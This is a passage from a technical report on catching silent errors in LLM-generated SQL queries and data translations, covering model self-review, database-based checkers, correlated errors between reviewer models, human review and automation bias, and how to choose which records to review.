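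The models also had to name the type of error. They did best with a wrong sort order, which they named in 58% to 83% of cases, and a missing condition that the question had stated, which they named in 36% to 71%. They named duplicate-removal errors in at most 7% of cases and never named the wrong type of join, which can drop students who have taken no courses from a list that should include everyone. These figures do not measure how often the models noticed faulty queries, because a model may have flagged a query but given the wrong reason. The pattern still makes sense, because a reader can find a missing condition by comparing the question with the query, whereas the effect of a join depends on the data.

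Models seem to do much worse when they review their own queries. In *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote queries within four systems and then judged whether each was correct. It caught only 8% to 43% of the wrong ones, compared with 86% in the test by Liu and colleagues, where none of the systems used Claude. In *ErrorLLM* (2026), GPT-4o caught 29% of its own wrong queries, compared with 85% in the earlier test. Gong and colleagues attribute Claude's low figures to a model's preference for its own output, but the prompts also differed between the studies, so this may be only part of the explanation.

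SQLens, the system that they built, adds evidence from the database. In one example, a user asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch, and the correct answer is 26. The model's query has three faults:

- It searches for "jesenik" in lower case.
- It searches for the gender "Female", although the column contains "F".
- It joins clients to accounts by comparing two unrelated identifiers.

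The query returns 0, which might make a reviewer suspicious. With the first two faults corrected, it returns 23, which looks plausible. SQLens can detect the wrong names because the conditions that use them match no rows, and the wrong join because the database defines no such link.

SQLens caught 45% to 76% of the wrong queries, depending on which system wrote them, but 18% to 47% of its alarms were false. Signals from the database were generally more reliable than the model's own judgements and found more errors.

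*ErrorLLM* instead trains a small model on examples of wrong queries. The model caught 76% of the errors in queries from GPT-4o, and 80% of the errors it flagged were real. Relying on the database's own error messages caught only 3%.

A false alarm can also damage a correct query, because models tend to change a query whenever someone reports an error in it. In the same study, one self-correction method reduced a strong system's share of correct queries from 71.4% to 61.3%. Looking for more evidence after an alarm is therefore safer than immediately rewriting the query.

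### Models that review tool results and data

Other reviewers check what a tool returns to an agent. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such components from IBM Research. One of them, Silent Error Review, targets replies that carry the success code 200 but contain text like "Service under maintenance". It gives a model the user's request, the tool's reply and, optionally, the tool's documentation. The model classifies the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished, and the agent can then try again.

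In a test with database questions, adding this review nearly doubled the average share of requests that the agent fully or partly accomplished, and the agent needed fewer steps. The paper does not report how often the review rejected a good result. The problems in its examples are also easier to detect than a unit error, because the reply mentions them. An empty list caused by a wrong unit contains no such clue.

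Another component, SPARC, reviews a tool call before it runs. Fixed rules check names and types, a model judges whether the values fit the request, and the software converts dates or currencies if the tool's documentation requires it. With SPARC, GPT-4o's success rate on single attempts at airline tasks rose only from 47.0% to 48.5%. The share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%.

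Models can also search whole tables for errors. Plazotta and Klettke (2026), in *Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?*, planted errors in 48 datasets and tested ten models. Some datasets were simple lists, such as colours with the word "tree" among them. Others contained customer records with contradictions, such as an age that did not match the date of birth. On the customer data, the six commercial models found 90% of the errors in tables with 1,000 values and 81% in tables with 20,000, excluding failed runs. When 1% of the values were wrong, GPT-5.1 found 90% of the errors in the small table and 30% in the large one. Splitting a large table into batches would probably help.

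Between 70% and 90% of the missed errors in the customer data were streets that did not exist in the given city. The models apparently lacked the street names needed to detect these errors. Plazotta and Klettke call their measure accuracy, but it is the share of errors found. They give no false alarm rate, although some models reported words that were not in the data.

### Signals from inside the model

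A model's internal activity can contain signs of an error that its answer does not show. Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, use such signs in a system called ReDD, which turns documents into database tables:

1. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, extracts each value from the text.
2. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at several layers and estimate the probability that the value is wrong.
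3. For each query, people label 50 extracted values as right or wrong to train the classifiers, and another 150 to calibrate them. A group of stronger models can do the labelling instead.
4. For each new value, the software keeps every verdict ("right", "wrong" or both) that the calibration makes plausible. It accepts the value only if "right" is the sole verdict left, and otherwise sends it for correction.

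The user chooses a tolerance α, which is 0.15 by default. The probability that the true verdict is among those kept is then guaranteed to be at least 1 − α, here 85%. This guarantee holds only if the calibration values and the new values are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have arrived in any order. It no longer applies if a supplier changes its units after the calibration.

Chao and colleagues state the guarantee for wrong values, but the calibration they describe counts right and wrong values together, which by itself would give a weaker guarantee. If 94% of the values are right, a detector that never flagged a value would be correct 94% of the time and meet the 85% target while missing every error.

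The measured results are much better than this minimum. The paper's summary reports that errors fell from up to 30%, the share of rows with errors on difficult data, to below 1%. The detailed results count individual values instead of rows. Across five datasets at the default setting, the share of values that were wrong or missing fell from 6.2–18.7% to 1.0–2.1%.

Getting the error rate below 1% takes more human work. On tables derived from Spider, 97.5% of the values were correct after people reviewed 9.2% of the extracted data, and 99.8% were correct after they reviewed 31%. These results presumably rest on the assumption that reviewers correct every error they see.

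The extra accuracy can be worth the work because many queries combine a large number of values. In the Spider tables, about 94% of the values were right without correction, but correction raised the share of database queries that returned exactly the right answer from 12% to 99%.

ReDD needs an open model because providers of closed models do not expose the models' internal activity. It also depends on labels that people assign by comparing each value with the document. If the document omits the currency, they can label a value "right" even when its currency is wrong.

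### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the wrong translations. If their errors are independent, 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both reviewers. But if they miss the same translations because neither knows that a supplier's prices are in thousands of yen, 30% still get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, it simplifies to:

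joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% |
| 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 0.56 | 20.8% |
| 1 | 30.0% |

The middle three correlations come from real models. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge whether statements were true or false. In one version of the test, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The lower correlation made little practical difference, because both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

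The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers. On one dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

In a group of ten weaker judges (five open models with two prompts each), the average correlation was 0.21. For n judges, the number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information is:

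n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Using reviewer models from different companies may therefore add less than it seems to, though the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those from one provider. Combining leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent information, but on one of two datasets the combined vote was less accurate than the vote of the three leading models alone.

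None of these studies tested data translation, where unstated conventions could make errors even more similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge also tend to err in the same places. It lists unstated conventions as a possible cause but could not separate their effect from that of other causes, such as similar training.

Asking each reviewer about two opposite statements can reveal some errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a reviewer that mistakes yen for dollars will probably accept "these prices are in dollars" and reject "these prices are in yen", so its answers will be consistent even though both are wrong.

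### What people catch

Human reviewers may know the business and can phone the supplier, but even specialists miss a lot. For the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, two people annotated each question independently and an expert reviewed the result. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* still found errors in 52.8% of 498 examples. For a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, reviewers had corrected 45% of the examples in one round and 5% in the next, but the same paper found errors in 62.8% of the 121 examples it could check. Both error rates include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

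One of the errors is a typical silent error. The question is about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The database function takes the longitude first, but the annotators wrote the latitude first, so the query searches around a place in Ukraine. Both numbers are valid in either position.

In the audit, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 ran its own queries on the database and wrote a report on each example, and human experts then checked every problem it reported. They confirmed 83% of these problems on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. The agent also found 86% of the 161 errors that an earlier team of experts had identified in BIRD, along with many that the team had missed. Access to the database probably helped, since the agent could test a suspected error instead of only reading the query.

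People often trust a computer's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. At Moonwell, a human reviewer approved the faulty price feed, which had also passed an automated review. A reviewer who writes down the expected unit and rough size of a value before seeing the model's answer can check the answer against them.

Reviewing the 107 alarms in the earlier example takes about three and a half hours at two minutes each, and more than nine in ten are false. Reviewers with this workload are likely to start dismissing alarms without much thought. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the 97 e-mails that could have warned them. A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by inserting a few known errors and counting how many they catch.

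A good display makes errors easier to see. For the two silent errors in the weather record, it could show the values before and after translation, with their units, and convert the results back with a trusted formula:

| Field | Source | Translation | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 18.5 °C | 18.5 °F | −7.5 °C |
| Time | 14:30 UTC | 1782217800 | 12:30 UTC |

Few reviewers would notice that the Unix timestamp 1782217800 is two hours early, but they would easily see the difference between 14:30 and 12:30. The units should come from the systems' documentation, not from the mediator.

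Sample values help a reviewer if they distinguish between the possible meanings. In the invoice table, the customer and the billing account are the same company on invoices 1 and 4. A reviewer who saw only those two rows would have no reason to reject the wrong match. Software can select the rows where the two columns differ, here invoices 2 and 3.

### Choosing what to review

Reviewing everything is expensive and may lower the quality of each review. It is usually better to concentrate on the records where an error would cost the most. Suppose a company translates 10,000 payments, 1% of which are wrong, and a wrong payment loses its full amount:

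| Payments | Number | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 each | 100 | 1 | $50,000 |
| $100 each | 9,900 | 99 | $9,900 |

A careful review of the 100 large payments covers about 83% of the expected loss with 1% of the work. A random sample of 100 payments would cover about 1% of the expected loss, unless the sample revealed a fault that affected many payments.

The ranking should use the amounts in both the source and the translation. If a mediator misses that amounts are given in thousands, a $50,000 payment appears as $50 and drops off a list ranked only by translated amounts. The reverse error turns a small payment into a large one.

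A person still needs to check a small random sample of the other payments, including some that the automatic reviewer accepted, because this is the only way to estimate how many errors the reviewer misses. If a person checks 300 random records and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1% a sample that size would have no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

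Some decisions deserve review whatever the amount, such as approving a new generated adapter or field mapping. An irreversible action, such as a payment to an outside account, needs review before it runs, but a wrong entry in a weather archive can wait for the next review sample.
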